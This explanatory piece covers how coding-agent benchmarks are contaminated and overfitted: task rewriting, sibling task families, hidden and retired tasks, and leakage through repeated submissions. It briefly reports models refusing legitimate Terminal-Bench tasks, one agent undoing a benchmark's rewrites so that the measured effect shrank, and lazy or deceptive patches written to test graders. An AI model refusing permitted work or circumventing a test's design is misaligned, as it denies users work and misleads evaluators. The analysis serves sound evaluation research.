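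An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task, both at temperature zero. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens. In one, the model then searched a single file and later put the new method in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the task. If an agent solves a task half the time and rewriting the task has no effect, one run on the original and one on a variant will still show a pass followed by a fail 25% of the time.

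Mahmud and colleagues therefore compare probabilities of success. If P(i, C) is the chance that an agent solves task i when its repository is C, the degradation on that task is

Δᵢ = P(i, original) − E[P(i, variant)]

where E is the average over all the variants that the program could generate. To estimate it, they ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 different variants. An agent that solves the original in 18 of 20 runs and the variants in 15 of 20 has an estimated degradation of 15 points. The standard error for that one task is about 12 points, so the result could easily be chance. Averaged over 28 such tasks, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points.

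One run per variant may seem too few, but for a fixed number of runs it gives the most precise average. If the program generates N variants and the agent runs K times on each, for R = N × K runs in total, the variance of the estimated success rate on variants is

(Kσ² + ν) / R

where σ² is the variance in difficulty between variants, and ν is the average variance between repeated runs on the same variant. A larger K increases the total whenever variants differ in difficulty. Suppose half the variants give an agent a 90% chance of success and the other half give it 50%, so that σ² = 0.04 and ν = 0.17. Twenty runs on 20 variants have a standard error of 10 points, while five runs on each of four variants have one of nearly 14. The disadvantage of a single run per variant is that it can't show which variants are the hard ones.

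The number of runs also determines how small a drop a study can detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for an agent with typical noise, detecting a 5-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes two full runs on each side of the comparison, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36. A few runs are therefore enough to detect SchrodingerRepo's largest effects, but not the smaller effects of reordering or rewriting code.

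### Small drops, with a few large ones

Mahmud and colleagues tested four models (Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.6-27B) in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, all of which Opus had already solved. They did 17,280 runs across the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

The score fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, significantly so in six. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant drop on average, so the rewriting affects some agents. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. The confidence intervals account for variation between runs but treat the 54 tasks as fixed, so they can't show how large the drop would be on the full benchmarks.

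A model's sensitivity to rewriting also depended on the harness. On the same SWE-bench Verified tasks, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent and 5.2 in OpenCode. If rewriting lowered scores mainly by making memorised solutions less useful, the two drops should have been closer, because the model's weights are the same in both harnesses.

Mahmud and colleagues report that the effect is concentrated in a few tasks. Three of the 26 SWE-bench Pro tasks account for about two thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop, and the other 23 lost about 2.5 points on average. But some concentration would appear even if the rewriting affected every task equally. If each task began with a 75% success rate and lost exactly 6.7 points, random variation over 20 runs would still make the three worst tasks account for about half of the total drop.

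The results for individual tasks are also weak evidence, so claims about which tasks cause the average drops are less well supported than the drops themselves. Only 14 of the 432 combinations of task, model and harness have an interval that excludes zero. With exact 95% intervals, chance would produce about 22, or fewer if many tasks have success rates close to 0% or 100%. On one task, MiniMax's success rate in OpenCode rose by 55 points after the rewriting.

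Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 runs in detail and found several ways a rewrite can interfere with a run without affecting memory. Opus searched for a word from the bug report and was misled by decoy strings. Kimi saw a test fail, wrongly blamed a split string and submitted its incorrect patch without trying to fix it. MiniMax noticed the rewrites in the latest commit and undid them before making its final changes. Runs like MiniMax's make the measured drop too small, because the agent ends up working with the original code.

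### Comparing the two experiments

VDL keeps file, class and function names the same, and only about a fifth of variants include the rewrite that renames local variables. A model that has memorised a Django fix can therefore still recognise the repository. On SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by an average of 1.25 points with mini-SWE-agent and 1.65 with OpenCode, much less than with SchrodingerRepo's full disguise.

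The two studies used different models and tasks, so their totals aren't directly comparable, but similar changes had similar effects. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, reordering definitions lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and rewriting the code around the bug lowered them by 1.2 to 2.8. Changing the form of code seems to lower agents' scores by a few points at most, while replacing a project's vocabulary lowers them more.

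The average drop with VDL was larger on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, at 1.88 points in mini-SWE-agent and 3.65 in OpenCode. If memorisation alone caused the drop, it should be larger on SWE-bench Verified, which has been public for longer and where OpenAI found more and stronger signs of recall. The drop is probably larger on SWE-bench Pro because its repositories are larger and more complex, so decoys and clutter do more harm.

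However, the evidence for a difference between the benchmarks is not strong. In mini-SWE-agent, the difference depends entirely on Opus, because the other three models lost an average of only about 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro. The difference is clearer in OpenCode, where Opus lost the least of the four models. With only 26 and 28 tasks, a different selection could change the comparison.

### Shorter requests are a different test

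Users of coding agents rarely write requests as complete as a GitHub issue. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) found in *RealSWE* that 88% of real requests to coding agents contained little beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. When they rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks as short, casual requests, seven models' scores fell by an average of 6.4 points.

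Those requests differ from the originals in both wording and content, so Kim and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately on four of the models. When they changed only the style and kept all the information, the average score stayed the same for bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points for new features. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant, which is consistent with the small effect of rewording in SchrodingerRepo. When they removed the description of how the program should behave once the bug was fixed, the score fell by 8.0 points.

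An agent with no memory of a task will do worse if the request leaves out what the program should do. The short requests are therefore a good test of how agents cope with vague users, but they change more than the task's surface, and the drop in scores doesn't measure memorisation. They may even make memory more useful, as do tests that check unstated details.

### What a drop can show

If a drop is larger than the variation between repeated runs, it shows that the agent is sensitive to the surface of the task. That is useful to know in itself, because a developer who wants to use an agent on private code with unusual names should expect it to be slower and less reliable there. To attribute the drop to memory, researchers also need tasks that the model can't have memorised, from the same projects and with similar starting scores. The estimate of the memory effect is then

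(drop on published tasks) − (drop on new tasks)

Measuring both drops takes enough runs to distinguish them from random variation. Under the assumptions used earlier for SchrodingerRepo's control, running each version of the 110 new tasks ten times instead of once would reduce the margin for random variation from about 6 points to about 2.

Researchers can also test for memorisation by comparing score drops across the published tasks. Chen and colleagues had already rated how much their models could recall about each SWE-bench Verified task. If disguising a task lowers scores by blocking recall, a model's score should fall more on tasks whose patches it could recall than on tasks of similar difficulty where it recalled nothing. If the score falls about equally on both, unfamiliar names are a better explanation.

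A model that scores just as well on the rewritten tasks may still have memorised the originals. For example, renaming Django's username validators leaves `$` and `\Z` unchanged, because they are part of Python's regular expression syntax. A model could still recognise the code and reproduce the memorised fix.

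## Building families of tasks from a seed task

Unlike renaming Django's validators, a sibling task that needs the same skill but has a different correct answer can catch a model that remembers `\Z`. The multi-line filter in the first section's example is one such task. However, a new answer may also be harder to find, and someone has to write it, check it and build tests for it.

### Where one family ends and the next begins

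In *AGIBenchmark*, a test of agents on travel, office and software jobs, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write, "Changing a name or a constant creates a variation, not a new family." They require each family to have its own objective, information, tools and way of checking the result. By that rule, if the seed task is to set up a web server on port 8080, changing the port to 9000 keeps the task in the same family, even though a remembered command with the old port would fail. Finding out why the server rejects uploads would belong to a new family.

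The rule also affects how much evidence researchers claim a benchmark offers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in 1,080 runs, which they count as runs on 24 tasks, one per family, not as 1,080 independent problems.

### Constructing and checking a family

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic Skill Learning*, built 35 families with 408 tasks in total, adapting tasks from six benchmarks that include Terminal-Bench. They wanted to know whether notes that an agent writes while practising on one task help with other tasks that need the same skill. Building a family from a seed takes five steps:

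1. State the goal that must stay fixed in every task.
2. List what may vary, such as the data, file formats or kinds of damage.
3. Write new tasks within those limits. Here, human experts did this together with AI agents.
4. Give each task a container that can be reset, its own reference solution and a private verifier. Keep the solution and the verifier out of the agent's reach.
5. Run each reference solution against its verifier, and have a second expert review the task.

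Zhu, Li and colleagues required at least three separate checks per task and rejected tasks that were only mechanical edits of others. They kept 408 of 444 candidates, and the reference solutions pass all 2,807 checks.

Those steps show that each task is solvable, but not that the seed's answer fails on it. AGIBenchmark has a control that could be adapted to check this. In some of its runs, the agent receives an outdated fact and then a correction, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues confirmed for every family that a solution based on the outdated fact fails. Developers of a task family can similarly run the seed's reference solution against each sibling's verifier. If the verifier accepts that solution, the sibling can't expose an agent that has memorised the seed.

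Developers also need to check that the siblings are about as difficult as the seed. For their main experiment, Zhu, Li and colleagues kept only families on which an agent without notes had at least two imperfect results. This removed families that were too easy to be informative, but it didn't ensure that the siblings were as difficult as the seed. Developers could do that by running models trained before the seed was published and discarding siblings on which these models score much higher or lower than on the seed. For a new benchmark, they can more simply write the whole family first and then choose at random which task to publish, so that the published task is on average no easier than its siblings.

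### The database-recovery family

One of the 35 families involves recovering data from SQLite, which stores a database in a single file. In write-ahead mode, SQLite records changes in a second file, the log, before copying them into the main file. The log is a series of frames, each containing a new copy of one database page and a checksum to detect damage. If SQLite can't read the log, it shows only the older data in the main file.

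A task called `db-wal-recovery` is in the list of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), so a seed of this kind is public. The goal in all 11 tasks of the family is to reconstruct the data. Zhu, Li and colleagues vary the log's encoding, the integrity of the main file and the frames, the depth of recovery, and the database's structure and pattern of updates. The tasks in this table are invented, but they show how such changes defeat a remembered solution:

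| Task | Encoding of the log | Integrity | Recovery depth | Why the seed's method fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Every byte combined with one fixed value | All frames intact | Each row changed once | – |
| Sibling 1 | Bytes combined with a repeating four-byte key | All frames intact | Each row changed once | It decodes the log into nonsense |
| Sibling 2 | None | One frame damaged | Each row changed once | It treats damaged data as valid |
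| Sibling 3 | None | All frames intact | Rows changed three times, the last change never confirmed | It keeps a change that the database had not accepted |

The rows would also differ from task to task, so a remembered output file would fail on all of them. The values should be irregular, because regularly spaced ones would reward an agent for guessing missing data from patterns. Letta's *db-wal-recovery* (2026), a public guide for agents that shares the task's name, warns against such guessing.

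On seven held-out tasks from the real family, an agent without notes passed an average of 47.3% of the checks. With notes from practice on the seed, it passed between 70.5% and 90.5%, depending on which of six methods produced the notes. Practice on one task can therefore help a great deal with other tasks in its family. But during practice the agent also had the public list of permitted variations, which suggests what to prepare for, so an agent with only the seed might write narrower notes.

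Practice didn't always help. In a family about truncated SQLite files, the agent passed 91.5% of the checks without notes, but 74.7% and 56.9% with notes from two of the methods. In a family about filtering bank transactions, all six methods lowered the score, from 67.8% to between 51.5% and 65.2%. Notes fitted too closely to the seed task would lower scores like this, but the notes may have done harm in other ways, and each family had only six held-out tasks.

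### Terminal-Bench-Evo

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to all of Terminal-Bench. Its Terminal-Bench-Evo, released in June 2026, turns each of the 89 tasks into a chain of versions with the same overall goal. In one chain, the agent always has to publish a web page on port 8080, but the versions change how it deploys the page, where the server finds the file, who has permission to write, and which branch of the repository it may use.

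They wrote four new versions of every task, 356 in all, and removed four that were invalid. With the seeds, that makes 441 tasks in 85 chains of five and four chains of four. Each new version has one main kind of change:

| Main change | Versions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Input, output or data format | 173 | 49.1% |
| Folders, modules or intermediate steps | 47 | 13.4% |
| Commands or programming interfaces | 37 | 10.5% |
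| Dependencies, tools or the environment's abilities | 28 | 8.0% |
| Meaning of the task, policy or scoring rule | 16 | 4.6% |
| Other changes particular to one task | 51 | 14.5% |

In 138 of the 352 new versions, the main change is the location of an input or output file. This would catch an agent that replays a stored solution without reading the instructions, but an agent that remembers the solution and reads the instructions only has to substitute the new path. These versions are better described as variants that need a small adjustment than as siblings that need a new answer. Developers could identify them by changing the path in the seed's reference solution and running it again. Some of the task-specific changes are more demanding, such as requiring a program in Python when the seed required it in R.

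Xu, Li and colleagues tested eight models in Terminus 2, Terminal-Bench's reference harness:

| Model | Tasks solved | Chains solved in every version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8% | 39.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 51.8% | 34.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 41.0% | 18.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 40.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 37.6% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.4% | 9.0% |

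These scores combine the 89 seeds with the later versions, so they can't be used to calculate an overfitting gap. GPT-5.5's 62.8% could come from equal scores on both groups, or from 80% on the seeds and 58% on the later versions.

Separate scores would still be hard to interpret because the later versions are probably harder. Xu, Li and colleagues put the simpler changes first and the more complex ones later, and each version keeps the earlier changes. By the fifth version, the agent has to satisfy four rounds of changes at once. Scores could fall along the chain because memorised solutions help less, because the tasks are harder, or both. Applying each change directly to the seed, in a separate task, would stop the changes from accumulating. Results from models older than Terminal-Bench could then be used to estimate how much difficulty the changes still add.

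Agents can also learn from the chains during the test. When Xu, Li and colleagues gave the agents a record of earlier versions and what had changed, the average share of tasks solved rose from 43.6% to 46.0%, and the share of chains completed rose from 21.5% to 27.6%. This learning is useful for the benchmark's purpose, which is to study how agents adapt to changing software. But to measure what an agent had memorised before the test, developers should start every task in a fresh session.

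### Where UniCode's 31.2% comes from

*UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect on programming contest problems, with an average drop of 31.2% when models moved from published problems to altered ones. The models wrote a short program for each problem, with no repository to explore and no terminal. Zheng and colleagues generated the 132 altered problems from problems dated May 2023 to March 2024 in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest questions.

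They altered the seeds in five ways. Their examples start from a classic problem, finding the longest increasing sequence that remains after deleting numbers from a list:

| Change | Example | Effect on difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New story | Find the longest period of growth in share prices | Little or none |
| New rule | Allow equal numbers next to each other | Little |
| Larger input | Use lists of 100,000 numbers, so that the usual slow method takes too long | Harder |
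| Chained steps | Find the longest sequence that rises and then falls | Harder |
| Merged problems | Combine two unrelated ideas in one problem | Usually harder |

Changing a rule is the best test of memory, because a remembered program will use "greater than" where the new problem needs "greater than or equal to", yet the problem is barely more difficult. Zheng and colleagues found that rule changes consistently lowered scores, while some models coped well with a new story. But the largest drops came from chaining steps and merging problems, and o4-mini, an OpenAI model, scored 37% lower on larger inputs. A good deal of the 31.2% average drop therefore comes from added difficulty.

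The choice of seeds probably also increased the drop. Zheng and colleagues used problems that models had previously done well on. Some of those successes would have been lucky, so scores would tend to be lower on almost any new set, even one of equal difficulty.

They also altered some of the new problems a second time, producing 68 more. Scores fell by a further 7.9% on average. They suggest that the first drop was larger because the first round of changes had removed memorised shortcuts. That may be part of the reason, but the first comparison, unlike the second, began with problems that models were known to do well on. If a model already fails many problems, its score has less room to fall.

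Individual wrong answers provide more specific evidence. In one seed task, the goal is to find the largest product of a selection from about 13 numbers, which a program can do by trying every combination. The altered task has up to 200 numbers and requires a selection of a fixed size. Some models still tried every combination, which would take far too long. Zheng and colleagues call this "seed-problem regression", a return to the logic of the original. This suggests recall but doesn't prove it, because a weak programmer who had never seen the seed might make the same mistake.

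### Three ways to score a family

The family mean is the average score within each family, averaged again over all families:

U = (1/F) Σ_f (1/k_f) Σ_v R_fv

Here F is the number of families, k_f the number of tasks in family f, and R_fv the agent's score on task v of that family. Every family has equal weight, regardless of how many tasks it contains.

A second score is the share of families in which the agent solves every task. A third is the seed–sibling gap, the score on the seeds minus the score on their siblings. Suppose three agents attempt ten families, each made up of a seed and four siblings:

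| Agent's results | Family mean | Families solved completely | Seed–sibling gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything in six families and nothing in four | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Solves all ten seeds and two siblings in each family | 60% | 0% | 50 points |
| Solves three tasks in each family, including six of the ten seeds | 60% | 0% | 0 points |

All three agents have the same family mean. The first has mastered some skills and lacks others, the second probably remembers the seeds, and the third is unreliable everywhere. The gap between seed and sibling scores is the only way to tell the second and third agents apart, and it works only if seeds and siblings are equally difficult.

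The share of completely solved families falls as families get larger. An agent with an independent 90% chance of solving each task would solve every task in a family of three 73% of the time, and every task in a family of five 59% of the time. This score is therefore comparable only between benchmarks with families of the same size.

Partial credit can also inflate a family mean. In the main experiment by Zhu, Li and colleagues, the agent without notes had a family mean of 72.3% on the 155 held-out tasks when they counted the share of checks passed, but 32.5% when they counted only tasks on which it passed every check.

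### How many independent tasks a family is worth

Siblings provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. If an agent can't decode a damaged log, it will probably fail several tasks in the recovery family for that one reason. For N tasks in families of k, the effective sample size is

N / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between an agent's results on two tasks from the same family. If r is 0, siblings are as informative as unrelated tasks, and if r is 1, each family counts as a single task. For 89 families of five and r = 0.6,

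445 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 131

so the 445 tasks count as about 131. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about 4.4 points, compared with 2.4 points for 445 unrelated tasks and 5.3 for the 89 seeds alone.

The results on Terminal-Bench-Evo suggest that a correlation of 0.6 within a chain is realistic. If GPT-5.5's results within a chain were independent, it would have solved about 10% of the chains completely, but it solved 31.8%. If each chain has its own success rate and these rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for such data, then the success rates on single tasks and whole chains imply a correlation of about 0.4 for GPT-5.5 and 0.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the other six models in between. These are only estimates, because the calculation doesn't account for any rise in difficulty along the chain.

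Adding more siblings to each family soon stops helping. With r = 0.6, 89 families can never count for more than about 148 independent tasks (89/0.6), however many siblings developers write. If they spread 444 tasks over 148 families of three, the effective sample size would be about 202. Adding new families therefore helps more than extending existing ones, although new families usually take more work.

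Correlation within families makes the seed–sibling gap more precise, because each seed is compared with its own siblings. With r = 0.6 and scores near 50%, the gap across 89 families of five has a standard error of about 3.7 points, compared with about 5.9 points for 89 seeds and 356 unrelated tasks. Researchers need to preserve this pairing when they calculate uncertainty. Zhu, Li and colleagues do so by resampling whole families instead of individual tasks, which gives a 95% interval of 3.5 to 12.7 points for the 7.8-point gain from one of their methods.

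### When agents learn the generator

Anyone who can generate siblings for a test can also generate them for training. *T1* (2026) describes a pool of 37,484 terminal tasks generated by a method called RST. RST extends the solution to a seed task, adjusts the instructions and verifier to match, runs the result, and then uses the new task as a seed. Ivison and colleagues list several other training methods that start from seed tasks. If a developer trained an agent on thousands of siblings of Terminal-Bench's tasks, the seed–sibling gap could disappear even though the agent remained weak on everything else. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that models could overfit to UniCode's generator in this way.

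Practice on varied damaged logs, like practice on varied NumPy 2 repairs, can teach a real skill. But if the generator always encodes the log with one of three keys, an agent can pass every sibling task by trying all three, and it would still fail on a real log encoded with a different key.

A large number of possible tasks offers little protection against overfitting. If encoding, integrity and depth each have three settings, there are 27 combinations, but three well-chosen tasks are enough to expose every setting once.

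A generator can also leave the same pattern in many families. *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) covers work ranging from finance and law to travel, and many of its harder tasks contain competing bundles of evidence, outdated revisions and decoy records. An agent that learns to find the latest revision and ignore the decoys could raise its scores in all of those fields. This habit is often sensible, but the higher scores wouldn't show that the agent had learned any finance or law.

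Hiding some of the settings is the easiest defence. Zhu, Li and colleagues publish what may vary in each family but keep the verifiers private. Developers could go further and reserve some values for the final test, such as a key or a kind of damage that appears in no public task. They would have to write a few more reference solutions, but the test would then expose an agent that had learned only the public settings. It still wouldn't expose a habit that works on every task from the generator.

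Holding out whole families is a stricter test. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried out their software and tools on eight separate families, none of which is among the 24 in the final test. Siblings of the tuning tasks would be a poor substitute, since even the harness tuned on three seed tasks helped somewhat with other tasks in their category. However, holding out families makes the score less precise. If developers held out 30 of 89 families, with five tasks each and r = 0.6, the 150 tasks would count as about 44 independent ones, and the standard error for a score near 50% would be 7.5 points.

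The third defence is to have different people, or a different generator, make new families. This also removes patterns that the old families shared, but it is the most expensive option. Xu, Li and colleagues needed human experts to write or correct the reference solutions for their harder versions. Automatic generation has other drawbacks. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes a generator that discards about half of its candidates. It relies on a strong model to confirm that the rest are solvable, which excludes tasks beyond that model's ability. The generated tasks resemble contest problems more than the vague requests of real users.

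Contest problems are much cheaper to produce. UniCode generates one for about four cents, partly because a slow but simple program can calculate the right answers for small inputs. Terminal jobs rarely have such a program. Even for contest problems, the tests are only 94.5% correct, and when Zheng and colleagues examined 115 problems that no model had solved, they removed nine as invalid. Keeping those nine in the benchmark would have widened the apparent gap between seeds and siblings.

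A developer who has both kinds of held-out family can test directly whether an agent has learned patterns specific to the generator. The developer trains the agent on sibling tasks, then tests it on unseen families from the same generator and on families of similar difficulty by other authors. If the score rises on the first group but not on the second, the agent has probably learned those patterns.

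## New, hidden and retired tasks

Benchmark developers can also limit overfitting by collecting tasks newer than the model under test, keeping tasks secret, or withdrawing tasks once solutions have spread. However, new tasks arrive in small batches of uneven difficulty, outsiders can't check secret tasks for faults, and withdrawing tasks makes old scores hard to compare with new ones.

### Collecting tasks newer than the model

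A model can't have memorised a bug fix that someone wrote after its training ended. Two projects collect tasks on this basis: SWE-rebench, which supplied the newer tasks for testing SchrodingerRepo, and SWE-bench-Live, which Microsoft researchers launched in 2025. Both largely automate these steps:

1. Search GitHub for recent pull requests that resolve an issue and change the project's tests, as the original SWE-bench did.
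2. Have a language model work out how to install the project, then build a container from its instructions.
3. Run the tests before and after the human fix, and keep the task if at least one test goes from failing to passing.
4. Record the issue's date, so that testers can pick out tasks newer than a given model.

A model's release date is a safer dividing line between old and new tasks than its stated training cutoff, because later stages of training may include material from after the cutoff. A task published in March is new for a model released in February but not for one released in June, so benchmark maintainers have to keep collecting tasks.

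Few pull requests qualify as benchmark tasks. Jimenez and colleagues kept 2,294 out of about 90,000, from years of work on 12 projects. Chen and colleagues had 110 tasks from SWE-rebench's March 2026 edition. For a score near 50%, the standard error on 110 tasks is 4.8 points, and the difference between scores on two such editions has a standard error of 6.7 points. If testers run one agent on the March tasks and an agent that is truly 5 points better on the April tasks, the better agent will score lower nearly a quarter of the time.

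Editions also differ in difficulty. GPT-5.4 mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of the March tasks. Memorisation may explain part of that gap, but the new tasks come from different projects and could be harder. Testers can check for a change in difficulty by running one older model on every edition, as long as its developer still offers it.

Replacing a whole benchmark causes the same problem. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces new tasks for a benchmark that measures whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while the model SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Lower scores are expected because the new reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. SWE-2 may have dropped further because it had fitted the old tasks more closely, or because it is worse at large changes.

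### New repositories that contain old code

Recently created repositories can contain older code. The first step of BenchChecker tests whether a model can complete distinctive snippets from a repository. Wu and colleagues applied this step to RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark, using 580 repositories created in the last three months of 2023, a period almost entirely after the stated training cutoffs of the three models they tested.

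BenchChecker found strong signs of memorisation in 78 repositories for CodeLlama-34B, 82 for DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite and 68 for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues report this as about 15% of repositories, although these counts amount to 12% to 14%. If they estimated the models' guessing rate correctly, chance should produce no more than about 29 such results per model.

They attribute this to new repositories reusing old code and documentation. For example, BenchChecker flagged one collection of Java teaching projects for all three models, and GitHub has hosted a similar project under the same name since 2018. Models completed up to 60% more lines exactly in the flagged repositories than in the others. Widely copied code is easy to predict, which may explain some of that advantage.

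Tasks built from recent bug fixes are less vulnerable to memorisation. Most of Django's code is old, but a model trained last year can't have seen a fix that a developer first wrote last month. It may have seen a fix that developers copied from a related project or an earlier version. Task collectors could catch these copies by searching older code for the added lines.

### SWE-Bench Pro's three sets

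SWE-Bench Pro combines public and hidden tasks. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, released it in 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access to tasks | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone | On a public leaderboard |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale only | Unpublished |
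| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from start-ups | Scale and its partners | On a separate leaderboard |

The open-source projects use copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built from the code to share it on the same terms. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* argues that AI companies are therefore unlikely to train on their code. But a licence doesn't stop a web crawler from copying the code, and OpenAI's test for recall found some cases of recall in this benchmark too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI added a note to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score when it launched the model in April 2026, saying that "labs have noted evidence of memorization".

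The commercial set offers better protection, since its code has never been public. Morph, a company that sells services for coding agents, copied Scale's commercial scores in September 2026. Four models ran in the same harness, mini-swe-agent, on both the public and commercial sets:

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Drop in points (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 (± 6.3) |
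| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 (± 7.0) |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 (± 7.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 (± 7.1) |

Harder tasks could explain why all four models scored lower on the commercial set, but they don't by themselves explain why GPT-5.4 lost 10.9 points more than Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 may have benefited more from familiarity with the public tasks, or it may be weaker on the kinds of software that start-ups write. The difference could also be due to chance, because it is the largest among six possible pairs of models and has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

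Such drops can mislead when the two scores come from different dates. Morph compares GPT-5's 41.8% on the public set with its 14.9% on the commercial set, a difference of 27 points. But the 14.9% dates from the benchmark's launch, when Scale Labs put GPT-5 at 23.1% on the public set, so the drop at launch was about 8 points. The other 19 points come from a later, higher public score for the same model.

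### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models improved in that time, but the test conditions also became more favourable. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at launch. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* lists it at 36.3% with a high reasoning setting, no cost limit and up to 250 turns. The current leaderboard lists it at 41.8%. About 18 of the 57 points therefore required no new model.

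The 80.3% also can't come from Scale's own leaderboard, where the highest score is 61.5%. Developers often use their own harnesses, and Morph lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which isn't on Scale's public or commercial leaderboards.

Real skill, memorised fixes, a harness tuned on the 731 tasks and training on similar tasks would all raise the public score. Passing tasks with faulty tests would also raise it, and an agent must pass some of those to score 80.3%. Scale could separate some of these causes by running an early and a recent agent on the held-out set. If the score rose by 57 points on the public set but only 45 on the held-out set, about 12 points would be specific to the public tasks. Comparing the rises instead of the scores largely removes the effect of any constant difference in difficulty between the two sets.

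Even that comparison would miss some memorisation. The held-out tasks are secret, but they come from open-source projects, so a model could have learned their fixes from GitHub. The commercial set would reveal that memorisation too.

Scores can rise sharply even when models have not seen the tasks. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), agents built complete web products through a series of feature requests. Across three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds on eight of the products rose from 3% to 53%. Replit, the coding platform behind the benchmark, published those products only in November 2026, after testing the models, so published solutions cannot account for the rise. This does not establish that progress on SWE-Bench Pro was equally genuine, but it shows that a large increase alone is not evidence of overfitting.

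### How a hidden set leaks

Developers learn something about a hidden set's tasks from every score they receive on it. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of an agent to a set of 276 tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. If a third of the tasks are coin flips, as in the earlier examples, each score has a standard error of 1.7 points, and the highest will overstate the agent's true score by about 3.2 points on average.

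A developer can also submit many versions of a harness, basing each on the one that has scored best so far. Over many rounds, this fits the harness to tasks that the developer has never seen. Separate results for each task or project speed this up, because they show where an edit helped. Benchmark owners can limit the number of submissions, round the scores, or publish a new score only if it beats the previous one by more than chance would explain.

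Testing a commercial model can leak hidden tasks more directly, because the company's servers receive the instructions and any code the agent opens. Unless the company agrees not to keep this material or train on it, a single run can expose much of the hidden set.

Repeated attempts also distort public scores. Morph describes a submitter who asked Scale in September 2026 not to publish a pending score of 570 out of 731 (78.0%). The submitter disclosed that seven of the patches followed earlier failures on the same tasks, and that 371 results contained traces of later public code or public tests. Readers could not have detected either problem from the score alone. The seven retries account for about one percentage point at most, but the 371 results cover about half the benchmark.

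### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken by reading them and running their tests. Nobody outside Scale and its partners can check the commercial set this way, and it came from the same process. If the commercial tests reject more correct patches than the public tests do, part of the drop in the table is measurement error. Outsiders also can't rerun a surprising result or read the failed attempts.

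Some newer benchmarks publish only a sample of their tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) released 24 tasks with their environments and graders and held back 76, while Catasta released eight products and held back nine. Outsiders can look for faults in the sample but must assume that the hidden tasks are of similar quality. Pigott checked that every reference solution earned full marks and that an unchanged repository earned zero. Nearly half of the tasks come with deliberately lazy or deceptive patches to test the grader.

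Publishing a sample also creates a test for overfitting. If agents later improve much more on the released tasks than on the hidden ones, exposure is a likely cause. With 24 released and 76 hidden tasks graded as pass or fail, the gap between the two scores would have a standard error of almost 12 points if both scores were near 50%. Partial credit and repeated runs make the scores more precise, but the test can still detect only large effects.

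### Retiring tasks from Terminal-Bench

Merrill and Shaw presented Terminal-Bench 2.0 as a harder successor to the original. With version 4.0, the team began revising the benchmark continuously instead of building each successor from scratch. Terminal-Bench removed eight of the previous version's 74 tasks, for these reasons:

- Two were saturated, meaning that every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts.
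- Two led models to refuse the work.
- Two had public solutions.
- Two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility.

The team also fixed 19 tasks. These changes can alter a score even if the agent stays the same. An agent that solved 37 of the 74 old tasks, including both saturated ones, would fall from 50% to 48.6% when those two were removed. If the two removed tasks were instead ones it had refused, its score would rise to 51.4%. Mehta and colleagues' trained model scored 12.1% on version 3 and 7.6% on version 4, but this drop doesn't mean the model became worse.

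This is why the update became 4.0 instead of 3.1. A new first number means testers must rerun their agents. The team changes it whenever the agent faces something different, such as new tasks, reworded instructions or more memory. Readers can directly compare scores from versions whose first two numbers match. Older releases don't follow this numbering system. Version 2.1 changed instructions and resources as well as tests, so its scores aren't comparable with those from 2.0.

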